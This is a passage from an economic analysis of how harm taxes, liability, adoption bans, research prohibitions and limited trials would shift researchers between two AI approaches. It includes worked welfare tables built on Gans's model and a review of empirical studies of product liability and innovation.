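Under ex post liability, B's researchers and users allow for the chance that they will have to pay for harm later, so B's unproven harm counts against it without a regulator estimating μ. If liability were unlimited, the expected payment for B in the sector that suits it best would be μδ. This equals the benchmark tax, so researchers would again go where the planner wants them. Gans reports that unlimited liability was also socially optimal in an earlier version of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues.

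With limited liability, nobody pays more than the value gained from the technology. An improved A is worth 2Δ in its best sector, which is enough to cover δ. The first version of B is worth only Δ, which is less than δ, so liability for its harm is capped at Δ and the expected charge falls from μδ to μΔ. This makes b equal to Δ − μΔ, which is less than B is worth under a tax on A alone and more than B is worth to society. The allocation of researchers under liability therefore lies between the allocations those two values would produce, and is never worse than the allocation under the tax (Proposition 8).

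The table gives the share of researchers on A under each policy, from the reward formulas with h(s) = √s and δ = 1.5Δ.

| Probability that B is harmful | No regulation | Either ban | Harm tax on A alone | Limited liability | Tax on both, or unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 88% | 0% | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| 0.33 | 88% | 0% | 3% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 88% | 0% | 3% | 24% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 88% | 0% | 3% | 50% | 97% |

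The last column is also the planner's choice. Compared with the tax, liability always moves researchers toward that choice, but in the middle rows it moves them only a small part of the way. The cap matters less when harm is mild. If δ is close to Δ, a first version of B earns nearly enough to pay for the damage it does, so liability comes close to the optimum.

What firms use depends on which approaches advance in the second period:

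| Policy | Neither advances | Only A advances | Only B advances | Share of firms on A if both advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | All use old A | All use new A | Half use old A, half use B | 2/3 |
| Adoption ban | Nothing in use | No research on A | All use B | No research on A |
| Research prohibition | All use old A | No research on A | Half use old A, half use B | No research on A |
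| Harm tax on A alone | Nothing in use | All use new A | All use B | (2Δ − δ)/(3Δ − δ) |
| Limited liability | Nothing in use | All use new A | All use B | (2Δ − δ)/(3Δ − δ − μΔ) |
| Tax on both | Nothing in use | All use new A | All use B | (2Δ − δ)/(3Δ − δ − μδ) |

With δ = 1.5Δ and μ = 1/3, the last three entries in the right-hand column are 33, 43 and 50 percent. Gans's January 2025 working paper has +μΔ in the liability formula, which looks like a mistake. That formula would give 27 percent, so firms would use A less under liability than under the tax, which contradicts his own explanation. The paper's appendix also leaves B's expected payment out of the researchers' rewards, but the shares in the first table include it.

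Gans also considers two other starting points. If both approaches are in use and both have proved harmful, an adoption ban leaves firms with neither approach and ends research, while a research prohibition stops both from advancing, so they remain harmful and half the firms use each. Under a tax or liability, researchers divide evenly between the approaches, and firms use any that advances far enough to be worth its harm. If B is in use and has no record of harm, a research prohibition on A leaves half the firms using A when B fails to advance and a third when B succeeds. Liability works better here than when B is untried, because once B has advanced a second step, its users gain enough to pay for any harm in full, and the cap on liability no longer distorts their choice.

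### What liability has done to the direction of innovation

In a common view, which the management scholar Michael Porter put forward in 1990, heavy product liability simply retards innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a small model to show that it should slow some innovation and speed up the rest. In the model, a technology has an expected profit v and a probability r of injuring someone, and an injury costs the firm H. A firm deciding how hard to work on a new technology should aim for a chance of success of

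x = (v_new − v_old) + (r_old − r_new) × H.

Suppose the new product would earn 0.2 more than the old one. Without liability, the firm aims for a 20 percent chance of success however risky the product is. If H is 1, it aims for 30 percent when the new product is ten percentage points safer than the old one, and for 10 percent when it is ten points riskier. If H is 2, it drops the riskier project. Very profitable technologies go ahead anyway, so liability matters most for those that only slightly improve on what exists. Galasso and Luo, unlike Gans, don't assume a fixed pool of researchers, so in their model more safety work at one firm takes nobody away from other work.

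The best evidence of a change in direction comes from limits on doctors' liability. Between 1985 and 2005, several American states capped the damages patients could win for pain and other non-economic losses. In earlier research that the chapter reviews, Galasso and Luo found that a cap reduced medical device patenting by 15 percent on average, with the largest fall in the fields where patients sue most often. They reason that doctors who face less risk of a lawsuit have less need for monitoring and diagnostic devices that prevent mistakes, so inventors produce fewer of them. The caps didn't seem to affect the most valuable patents. For AI, this suggests that liability can steer developers even when it falls on their customers, because customers who must pay for harm will ask for safer systems.

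Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Where firms' expected liability insurance costs were low or moderate, higher costs went with more research spending. The relationship turned negative only where costs were very high. The link was mainly with research on products and much weaker for research on production processes, which fits Viscusi and Moore's view that firms were designing safer products. But these are correlations, and total research spending doesn't show what the research was on.

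Liability can also stop useful work, including work that harms nobody. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products began to fail in the late 1980s. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million, according to Galasso and Luo, while its revenue from these implants was a few thousand dollars. In response, many other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Over the next five years, implant patenting fell substantially compared with patenting of other medical devices, even excluding the kinds of implant involved in the lawsuits. Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from most liability in 1998.

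Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting of polymers. The suppliers bore the legal risk, but invention fell further down the chain. An AI developer whose model goes into thousands of other companies' products is in a similar position to DuPont, and it could respond to liability by refusing some customers without changing its research. A developer of Scientist AI could also face lawsuits if its system served as the guardrail on an agent that did damage. Its expected legal costs might then exceed the harm it causes, and liability would push researchers away from B more than Gans's formulas imply.

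More recent work suggests that lawsuits affect what firms sell more than what they study. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits to new products at leading medical device firms. Firms, including those that hadn't been sued, launched fewer products in the categories with lawsuits. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and the study found no slowdown in patenting. In Gans's model, lower expected sales always move researchers, but in this industry they seem to have reduced product launches without changing research much. Patents are an imperfect measure of what researchers do, however, and the same number of patents could have come from different lines of work.

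### Slow courts and harm that is hard to trace

Gans assumes that courts identify every harm and make the right people pay. *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, disputes this. One company builds a general AI model, a second adapts it, a third runs it on a platform, and many others put it into their products. If something goes wrong, a court has to work out which of them was at fault, and the technology may have changed greatly by then. Many cases never reach a court, because contracts send customers to private arbitration or because judges are reluctant to hear claims about diffuse harms. The R Street Institute expects developers to respond with defensive design and large companies with many lawyers to benefit most.

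The piece argues both that litigation will overwhelm developers and that many injured people will never get a hearing. Both could happen, to different companies or for different kinds of harm, but they have opposite effects on researchers. Expecting excessive claims makes an approach look worse than it is, as it did for implants, while expecting to escape payment makes a harmful approach look better.

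Escaping payment is the more serious problem for Gans's ranking, because the ranking depends on what a firm does when it gains nothing either way. A firm that uses the old version of A gains (1 − i)Δ and does more damage than that, but under limited liability it pays back exactly what it gained. Gans assumes that the firm then chooses not to use A. If the firm has even a small chance of not paying, using the old A becomes profitable. When neither approach advances, every firm then keeps using A and doing net harm, which a tax or an adoption ban would have prevented. Unlimited liability is more robust. With δ = 1.5Δ, it still deters use of the old A as long as courts collect for more than two thirds of the harm.

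Delay has a similar effect, because a payment ten years away matters less to a company that may not exist by then. Suing the wrong party also has this effect. Gans counts the gains of both suppliers and users towards what courts can collect, but he notes that tort law may hold only one of them liable, which would lower that limit. Galasso and Luo expect liability to shift from users to producers as AI systems become more autonomous, because producers will be better placed to control the risk. They would still keep some liability on users while systems need human supervision, so that users train properly and take care.

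How much liability deters developers also depends on what they believe. Gans gives everyone the same μ, but people who choose to work on an untried approach probably think it safer than others do. Someone convinced by LawZero's mathematical argument would expect to pay almost nothing for harm from Scientist AI, so liability would hardly deter them, even if most other experts put μ at one half. A tax would at least be based on the regulator's estimate, if the regulator could find a way to impose it.

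Gans concedes that even ex post liability is a fairly optimistic assumption in practice, and that bans are easier to impose. In *Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm*, Immordino, Pagano and Polo compare leaving firms alone, penalising them for harm, and requiring authorisation before they use an innovation. As harm becomes more likely, the best policy moves from no intervention to penalties, then to lenient authorisation and finally to strict authorisation. Where no research is at stake, they would rely on authorisation alone, and they accept softer rules for innovative industries only because strict ones discourage research. Their model covers how much research firms do and how they use the results, but not which approach researchers would move to. But it suggests that penalties after the fact suit a middle range of risk, whereas Gans ranks liability above taxes and bans for every μ up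 to one half.

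## A worked example in which researcher movement reverses the verdict

To decide whether to adopt a policy, a regulator needs to know where researchers would go under it and how it would change welfare, meaning total benefit minus total harm. We calculated the welfare figures below ourselves, using formulas that Gans gives only in algebraic form.

This example again covers the case in which A has advanced one step and proved harmful, while B is untried. One step of progress is worth Δ = 1, the harm is δ = 1.5, and the success curve is h(s) = √s. The example uses two values for μ, the probability that B is harmful. At 0.1, B is probably safe, and at 0.4, it is only slightly more likely to be safe than harmful.

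Each policy is assessed twice. Under "fixed" allocation, 88.3 percent of researchers work on A, the same share as without regulation, whatever the policy does to their rewards. Under "free" allocation, researchers move until none could earn more by switching. If every firm used today's A, welfare would be −0.25, or 0.5 if A did no harm.

### One figure in full

Without regulation and with μ = 0.1, 88.3 percent of researchers work on A, so the chance that A advances is √0.883, or 94 percent. The other 11.7 percent work on B, which has a √0.117, or 34 percent, chance of advancing. Each approach either advances or doesn't, independently of the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

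| What advances | Chance | What firms use | Welfare in that case | Chance × welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 61.8% | All use new A | 0.250 | 0.155 |
| Both | 32.2% | Two thirds use new A, one third B | 0.458 | 0.147 |
| Only B | 2.1% | Half use old A, half B | 0.131 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 4.0% | All use old A | −0.250 | −0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.295.

Welfare in each row is the sum of the firms' contributions. An improved A is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in the sector that suits it best, and B is worth 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.85 after allowing for possible harm. If only A advances, every firm uses it, and since average suitability is one half, welfare is 0.25. If both advance, the firms from position 0 to ⅔ choose A. Their suitabilities for A, 1 − i, add up to 4/9, so they contribute 4/9 × 0.5 = 0.222. The remaining firms have suitabilities for B that add up to 5/18, so they contribute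 5/18 × 0.85 = 0.236.

All the other figures are calculated the same way. A policy changes what firms use in each outcome and, if researchers can move, how likely each outcome is.

### The results

| Policy | μ = 0.1, fixed | μ = 0.1, free | μ = 0.4, fixed | μ = 0.4, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| Research prohibition | −0.120 | 0.131 | −0.177 | −0.038 |
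| Adoption ban | 0.145 | 0.425 | 0.068 | 0.200 |
| Harm tax on A alone | 0.329 | 0.435 | 0.260 | 0.218 |
| Limited liability | 0.330 | 0.436 | 0.266 | 0.247 |
| Tax on both approaches | 0.330 | 0.436 | 0.268 | 0.269 |

With free movement, the tax on both approaches reaches the social optimum, which puts about 6 percent of researchers on A when μ = 0.1 and about 80 percent when μ = 0.4.

The five policies rank in the same order in every column, from the research prohibition at the bottom to the tax on both at the top. (At μ = 0.1, the last two differ only in the fourth decimal place.) This agrees with Gans's propositions, which rank the policies against each other but not against doing nothing. The position of "no regulation" changes from column to column. In this example, a regulator would therefore need to know whether researchers will move when deciding whether to act, but not when choosing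 among the five policies.

### Why the ban looks worse than it is

If B is probably safe and researchers do not change approaches, an adoption ban on A appears to halve welfare, from 0.295 to 0.145. Firms can no longer use A, but most researchers are still working on it. B has a 34 percent chance of advancing, in which case welfare would be 0.425. Otherwise, firms have nothing to use. An analyst who assumed that researchers would not move would advise against the ban.

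Once researchers can move, they all leave A, because nobody can sell an improvement to it. B is then certain to advance, and welfare is 0.425, above the 0.295 without regulation. The ban lowers welfare by 0.150 through its effect on what firms use and raises it by 0.280 through its effect on research.

Nearly all of the ban's benefit in this example therefore comes from researchers changing what they work on, which corrects a large misallocation of research. The ban prevents little net harm because, without regulation, A usually advances far enough to be worth its harm, so old A remains in use in only about 6 percent of cases.

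The research prohibition also moves all researchers to B, but welfare is only 0.131, still lower than it would be from doing nothing. Half the firms keep using old A, and their net harm cancels about half the value the other firms get from B. The verdict on the prohibition is the same under both assumptions.

### Why the tax looks better than it is

With μ = 0.4 and fixed allocation, a harm tax on A raises welfare slightly, from 0.251 to 0.260, because firms stop using the old version of A when it would do more harm than good. But when both approaches advance, the tax lowers welfare from 0.333 to 0.317. Firms pay for A's harm and not for B's, so only a third of them choose A, when about 56 percent should.

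If researchers can move, the tax leaves about 3 percent of them on A. A's chance of advancing drops from 94 percent to 18 percent, while B's rises from 34 percent to 98 percent. The most likely outcome is now that only B advances, which has a probability of 81 percent. This is worth 0.200, less than the 0.250 from an advance in A alone. Welfare falls to 0.218, below the 0.251 without regulation. The tax adds 0.009 to welfare by changing what firms use, but the change in what researchers work on reduces it by 0.042.

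The loss is so large because the unregulated allocation was already close to the best one. At μ = 0.4, the optimum improves on no regulation by only 0.018, and nearly all of that comes from better choices by firms. Moving researchers from 88 percent on A to the ideal 80 percent adds just 0.001. At μ = 0.1, the optimum is 0.141 better than no regulation, and three quarters of the gain comes from moving researchers. The tax moves researchers by the same amount in both cases, since their movement doesn't depend on μ.

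The verdict on limited liability also reverses, but narrowly. With μ = 0.4, it looks better than no regulation if researchers stay put (0.266) and slightly worse if they move (0.247), because it leaves 24 percent of them on A. So once researchers can move, every policy in the table does worse than no regulation except the tax on both approaches, which Gans thinks may be impractical.

### How the verdict depends on B's safety

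With δ = 1.5 and the square-root curve, the verdicts also reverse at values of μ outside the table. The ban looks bad under fixed allocation but good under free allocation when μ is below about 0.32. The tax looks good under fixed allocation but bad under free allocation when μ is between about 0.34 and Gans's maximum of one half, and liability reverses in the same way above about 0.39. An analyst who wrongly assumed that researchers would stay put would therefore misjudge either the ban or the tax at almost any μ.

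A regulator is unlikely to know μ this precisely, but mistakenly intervening does less harm than mistakenly doing nothing. With free movement, the tax gains 0.140 over no regulation if μ is 0.1 and loses 0.033 if μ is 0.4. The ban gains 0.130 and loses 0.051 in the same two cases. A regulator who thought the two values equally likely would expect 0.327 from the tax, 0.313 from the ban and 0.273 from doing nothing. Either policy would be reasonable, despite a real chance of making things worse.

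### When only some researchers move

Actual researcher movement will usually fall between the two assumptions. The table shows welfare for different fractions of the full shift, which reduces the share of researchers on A from 88 percent to zero under the ban and to 3 percent under the tax.

| Part of the full shift | Ban, μ = 0.1 (no regulation: 0.295) | Tax on A, μ = 0.4 (no regulation: 0.251) |
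|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.260 |
| A quarter | 0.247 | 0.257 |
| Half | 0.318 | 0.250 |
| Three quarters | 0.375 | 0.240 |
| All | 0.425 | 0.218 |

The ban becomes better than doing nothing after about 41 percent of the shift, when 52 percent of researchers remain on A. An advance in B is worth 0.425, so B must succeed at least 0.295/0.425 = 69 percent of the time for the ban to break even. B's chance of success is the square root of its share of researchers, so it needs 48 percent of the pool. The first researchers to move improve the ban's result most, because B starts with so few.

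For the tax, the threshold is about 47 percent of the shift, which leaves 48.5 percent of researchers on A. The first half of the shift does 0.010 of damage and the second half does 0.032, because the later movers leave A with almost nobody. A regulator who watched only the early movement could conclude that the tax was doing no harm.

Time matters for the same reason. If few people can change direction within a year but many can within five, the ban could look like a failure in its first year and turn out well later, while the tax could look like a modest success at first and later become a mistake. How quickly scientists move is an empirical question, which Gans sets aside by assuming periods long enough that switching costs don't matter much.

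The 41 percent threshold also applies if everyone leaves A for B but their old skills are worth less there. If each counts as only a fraction of a researcher already on B, the ban still beats doing nothing as long as that fraction is at least 41 percent.

Some researchers might leave the field altogether. Under the ban, this does no extra damage, because work on A is useless anyway and only the number of researchers who reach B matters. Under the tax, leaving is much worse than moving to B. If μ = 0.4 and researchers leave A without joining B, the tax becomes worse than no regulation after only about a tenth of A's researchers have left.

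### Assumptions that produce the reversals

I would worry most about the assumption that research nearly always succeeds. Without regulation, A has a 94 percent chance of advancing under the square-root curve, so society rarely has to keep using the harmful old version. If every success probability were half as large, old A would remain in use more than half the time, and any policy that stopped firms from using it would look better.

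Both reversals then disappear. At μ = 0.1, no regulation gives 0.040, while the ban gives 0.085 if researchers stay put and 0.213 if they move. At μ = 0.4, no regulation gives 0.010, while the tax gives 0.142 if researchers stay put and 0.126 if they move. Movement still makes the tax less valuable, but the tax remains better than no regulation.

The tax's reversal disappears when success probabilities are about 11 percent lower than under the square root, while the ban's lasts until they are about 38 percent lower. Beyond that point, the ban is worth having even if no researchers move. Nobody knows how likely a given number of researchers is to produce the next large advance in agents, let alone in Scientist AI, so it is hard to say which side of these thresholds AI is on.

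The shape of the curve seems to matter less than its height. Economists who model AI progress also assume that doubling research less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working in parallel duplicate each other, an effect that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". They usually raise research effort to some power below one, and the square root is a power of one half. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also uses one half, so that halving the share of computing power spent on research slows progress to 71 percent of its previous pace. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.)

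Other models use different powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the number of researchers to the power of three quarters. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses an estimate of about 0.4 for human labour, based on data from the chess program Stockfish that it describes as by far the best available. These powers apply to the speed of progress rather than the chance of a single advance, but in Gans's model expected progress is the chance of an advance multiplied by its size, so the same power applies to both.

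Both reversals still occur if the power is 0.4 or 0.75. With a power of 0.4, the tax on A at μ = 0.4 lowers welfare from 0.26 to about 0.23 once researchers move. With a power of 0.75, it lowers welfare from about 0.25 to 0.20. The higher power makes crowding onto one approach less wasteful, so without regulation about 99 percent of researchers work on A, and the tax moves almost all of them away from it.

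These estimates are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software improved while computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more computing power. One chess program is also a narrow basis for predicting how fast a new approach to AI would advance.

The result also depends on the amount of harm, δ. The tax does badly at μ = 0.4 because one more step makes A worth using despite its harm. If δ is 1.8 instead of 1.5, that step makes A only barely worthwhile, and even with free movement welfare is higher with the tax (0.141) than without it (0.095). If the harm is milder, the tax can fail at a lower μ. With δ = 1.1 and μ at one third, the tax reduces welfare from 0.465 to 0.426 once researchers move, although it would raise welfare slightly if they did not move.

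These results assume that A's harm stays constant as A improves. If harm grows in proportion to quality, so that a harmful approach does damage equal to 1.5 times its quality, further progress on A reduces welfare. Welfare without regulation is then about −0.38 at μ = 0.1 and −0.43 at μ = 0.4. The ban gives the same positive figures as before, and the tax has the same effect as the ban because no version of A is worth the tax on it. Both policies are better than no regulation, whether or not researchers move.

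The calculation also leaves out any value B would have after this round of research. Including that value would favour policies that move researchers to B, and the tax would have to do more short-run damage before the verdict on it reversed.

The example shows that researcher movement can make a good policy bad or a bad policy good under assumptions that are not absurd. It doesn't show how often this happens. Nobody has measured δ or μ for any approach to AI, and modest changes in the success probabilities alone can remove the tax's reversal.

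## When harm is catastrophic, irreversible or discoverable before release

Gans ranks liability above a harm tax and a harm tax above either ban. His ranking depends on the assumptions that another step of progress makes a harmful approach worth using, that firms can drop an approach whenever they like, and that nobody discovers harm until firms use the approach. Any of these assumptions could fail for AI, which would change both what researchers earn and which approaches firms should use.

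### Harm that progress cannot outweigh

If δ is greater than 2Δ, doubling down has no purpose, because even an improved A does more harm than good. Gans concludes that severe harm strengthens the case for bans on either use or research.

The table below repeats the worked example with δ = 3 instead of 1.5, keeping Δ = 1, the square-root curve and a 10 percent chance that B is harmful.

| Policy | Welfare if researchers stay put | Welfare if researchers move |
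|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Research prohibition | −0.82 | −0.49 |
| Adoption ban, or harm tax on A | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Severe harm supports a ban on use much more clearly than a ban on research. A harm tax now has the same effect as an adoption ban, because even in the sector that suits A best, the tax is 3 and an improved A is worth only 2. Nobody would buy it, so no researcher would gain from improving it. Both policies do much better than no regulation, even if researchers can't move. A research prohibition alone still does worse than no regulation, because firms go on using today's A, which does more net harm than an improved version would. With these numbers and researchers free to move, the prohibition beats no regulation only once δ passes about 3.6.

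Under limited liability, a firm never pays more than it gained, so it owes no more for damage of 300 than for damage of 3. Firms in Gans's model still give up A, but only because courts always collect. If firms expected to pay only half of what they owed under the cap, about a third of researchers would stay on A, and welfare would be −0.28. That third would stay however large the harm δ was. Researchers comparing two dangerous approaches would have no financial reason to prefer the one with the milder worst case.

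Without the cap, greater harm would deter firms more. To keep firms from using an improved A, courts would have to collect damages for two thirds of the harm when δ is 3, but for less than 1 percent when δ is 300. No firm could pay such a sum.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that capped liability also leads developers to release products too readily. Suppose a product would earn 10 and has a one in ten chance of causing 200 in damage. The expected damage is 20, so nobody should release it. A developer who can lose only its revenue expects to pay 1 and releases it. A tax on the expected damage, charged before release, would take all of the 10, so the developer would have no reason to release it. Guerreiro and colleagues mention compulsory insurance as another way to charge for harm in advance, but they cite reports that major insurers are trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

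B also has to be safer when the potential harm is more severe. Gans gives both approaches the same δ, so a first version of B is worth using only if its probability of harm is below Δ/δ. That limit is 33 percent when δ is 3 and 1 percent when δ is 100. If δ is 3 and μ is 0.4, banning only A moves every researcher to B and gives welfare of −0.10. This is better than the −0.53 without regulation but worse than using neither approach. Someone who wants to ban agents because they might cause a catastrophe therefore needs very good evidence that Scientist AI would not cause one, or that its worst case is much milder.

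### Use that firms cannot undo

Firms in Gans's model choose again each period, so society can stop using an approach as soon as it proves harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies what happens when some firms can't stop. Its example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to reverse even if it harms learning.

In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will at some point cause a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. A sector using it at that moment has probability η of being unable to abandon it. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality.

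A planner should let a sector switch only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Each unit of the new technology's quality gives the sector α of output and δ of damage, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that δ is at least as large as α. The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology today. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector (λ is how fast a disaster arrives if one is coming). The bracket is what the trapped sector loses from then on, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

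The faster a technology grows, the more damage it can do. A short delay also gives up a smaller share of its benefits, since most of them lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore find that society should eventually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, and that adoption should fall towards zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate.

The table shows how strong the effect is for one set of illustrative numbers, which do not come from the paper. The probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes ten years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology get stuck with it. Each unit of quality yields 1 unit of output and, after a disaster, 1.5 units of damage. The discount rate is 5 percent, the old technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the two technologies start at equal quality.

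| Yearly growth of the new technology | Quality needed, relative to the old, while the risk is still 20% | Years until a sector should switch, if no disaster occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.67 times | 10.3 |
| 4% | 2.5 times | 10.6 |
| 4.5% | No quality is enough | 13.1 |

Waiting times differ less than quality thresholds because a faster technology reaches any given quality sooner, and because the risk falls to about 8 percent after ten years without a disaster. As planners grow more confident, they let more sectors adopt the technology, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

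Firms that ignore part of the damage will switch to the new technology too early, and sectors may switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector would correct this. A regulator that has to treat all sectors alike can generally improve the outcome but not reach the optimum. It can also do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Liability is less useful here than in Gans's model, because a payment can compensate people for a disaster but can't let a sector that is locked into the technology switch back.

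Acemoglu and Lensman take growth rates as given and have no researchers in their model, but their rule would affect what researchers gain from different kinds of work. A technology could be sold much sooner if researchers made it easier to abandon. If a tenth of sectors got stuck instead of half, the wait at 3 percent growth would fall from 10.3 years to 3.7. Making the technology more capable would do little to shorten the wait and might lengthen it. A moratorium of fixed length would not give researchers an incentive to make the technology easier to abandon. Gans (2024) argues in a commentary for Project Syndicate that people should look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

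Irreversibility can also protect the researchers who developed the harmful approach. An adoption ban removes the reward for improving A only if firms can stop using it. Firms that can't remain customers for every later version, so A's researchers have a reason to get it into as many sectors as possible before anyone discovers harm.

The argument for waiting depends on how people learn about harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without wide adoption. Gans's main model assumes that nobody learns anything about an unused approach, so a planner learns nothing by waiting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a similar view in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

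### Harm that researchers find first

Gans also considers a version in which researchers discover harm in the laboratory before firms use an approach. If a share s of researchers works on A and nobody finds a fault in either approach, the probabilities of harm become

- for A: μ(1 − s) / [μ(1 − s) + (1 − μ)]
- for B: μs / [μs + (1 − μ)]

These have the same form as his formula for learning by use, except that the share of researchers replaces the share of firms. Suppose μ is 0.4 and 88 percent of researchers work on A. If no harm appears, A's probability of being harmful falls to 7 percent, while B's falls only to 37 percent. B still looks risky mostly because few researchers have examined it.

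Being able to discover harm in the laboratory gives society another reason to move researchers. In the original worked example, with δ = 1.5 and μ = 0.4, suppose A has proved harmful. When people learn only through use, an adoption ban on A gives welfare of 0.20, below the 0.25 without regulation. If harm shows up in the laboratory, researchers who move to B are certain to discover whether it is harmful, and the regulator can keep it off the market if it is. Welfare under the ban is then 0.30. If researchers stay on A, few people examine or improve B, and welfare under the ban is only 0.07. Whether the ban raises welfare therefore again depends on whether researchers move, this time at a level of risk where the ban lowered welfare either way in the original example. With laboratory learning and free movement, the ban is better than no regulation at every μ up to one half, instead of only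 below about 0.32.

All this assumes that the people improving an approach also notice its faults and tell everyone. In Gans's model the signal of harm is public, so researchers can't hide it. Real researchers would lose their market if they reported a fault that triggered a ban, which gives them a reason not to look hard. Liability is better in this respect, at least where the expected payments are large, because a developer who finds the fault early avoids paying for it later. Gans expects laboratory findings to reduce mistakes under liability, since researchers and firms can act on them without waiting for a regulator.

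### Testing before approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy for harm that shows up in a limited trial. In the May 2026 version of their paper, one developer can sell an AI system to households over two periods, and harm to the whole population rises with the number of users. If the regulator expects the benefits to exceed the harm, it permits full release at once. Otherwise it limits the first period to a trial, then either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

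A trial with m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes it certain and α is below one, so the first testers add the most. The best trial has

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. Λ compares the benefit per household that the information could bring in the second period with the net damage per tester in the first.

Suppose there are a million households, a trial with 100,000 users is certain to produce information, and α is one half. A regulator who puts Λ at 0.05 would allow 6,250 users, which gives a 25 percent chance of producing information. A developer who puts Λ at 0.1 would want 25,000. Developers tend to want larger trials because they ignore most of the damage to other people and are more optimistic about the risks.

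Taxes and liability fail here because developers are optimistic. Suppose a system is worth 10 to each user and does 100 of damage per user if it proves harmful. The regulator thinks harm has a 20 percent chance and expects a net loss of 10. The developer thinks the chance is 5 percent, so even under unlimited liability it expects to pay only 5 and goes ahead. A tax of 20, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop the release. But it would not lead the developer to choose the right size of trial, because the developer also overestimates what it will earn after the trial. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed. It can't find out by asking, because developers who claim to be worried would pay less tax. It therefore has to set one rate for everyone, and some developers run trials of the wrong size.

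A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. Every developer in the model is, by assumption, at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants a trial at least as large, so they all test up to the limit. A developer more cautious than the regulator might run a smaller trial than society would like, and the limit wouldn't make it run a larger one.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced trials of this kind for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Some AI developers restrict releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely.

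If the developer can't take back a release, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend permitting only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. They model this case by giving the second period no weight, which ignores the possibility that a few irreversible uses might inform a decision about many others. A trial would be most valuable in that situation, provided it stayed small.

Their model has one developer and one system, so it doesn't tell us where researchers would go. Gans's model does if we add a trial of B that is small, cheap and always right. Society would then never use a harmful B, and the first step on B would be worth (1 − μ)Δ instead of Δ − μδ. Doubling down on A would be right only if

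μ > (δ − Δ)/Δ.

With δ = 1.5Δ, this raises the threshold from one third to one half, the highest value Gans allows. At μ = 0.4, the best share of researchers on A falls from 80 percent to about 32 percent, and maximum welfare rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Being able to reject B makes it more worth pursuing, so more researchers should work on it.

A harm tax on A and a compulsory trial of B would together produce this allocation when the success curve has the form s^k. B's researchers would earn nothing if it failed the trial, so they would take that risk into account themselves. The regulator then wouldn't need to know μ, which would remove the main practical obstacle to taxing both approaches. But the researchers would act on their own beliefs, so if they were too optimistic about B, too many would work on it. The trial would still protect the public, but it wouldn't recover the years those researchers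 had spent.

A trial also can't reveal every harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for harm that appears only in the long run, and assume some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial. Catastrophic harm may be the hardest kind to find in a trial, because it could require many users or a more capable system than the one tested.

### Bans that researchers expect to end

The number of researchers a ban moves away from A depends on how likely they think the regulator is to legalise an improved version. The table uses Gans's pricing rule and the square-root curve, and assumes that the regulator would legalise only the improved version and would not tax it.

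| Chance that the regulator legalises an improved A | Share of researchers on A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 86% |
| 100% | 97% |

If B is probably safe, doubts about the ban reduce its value. With δ = 1.5 and μ = 0.1, a ban is worth 0.43 if everyone believes it will last and 0.28 if everyone expects the regulator to lift it. At μ = 0.4, the first figure falls to 0.20 and the second to 0.26. The ban is then worth more when people expect it to be lifted, because society would want most researchers on A anyway and that expectation happens to bring research closer to the best allocation.

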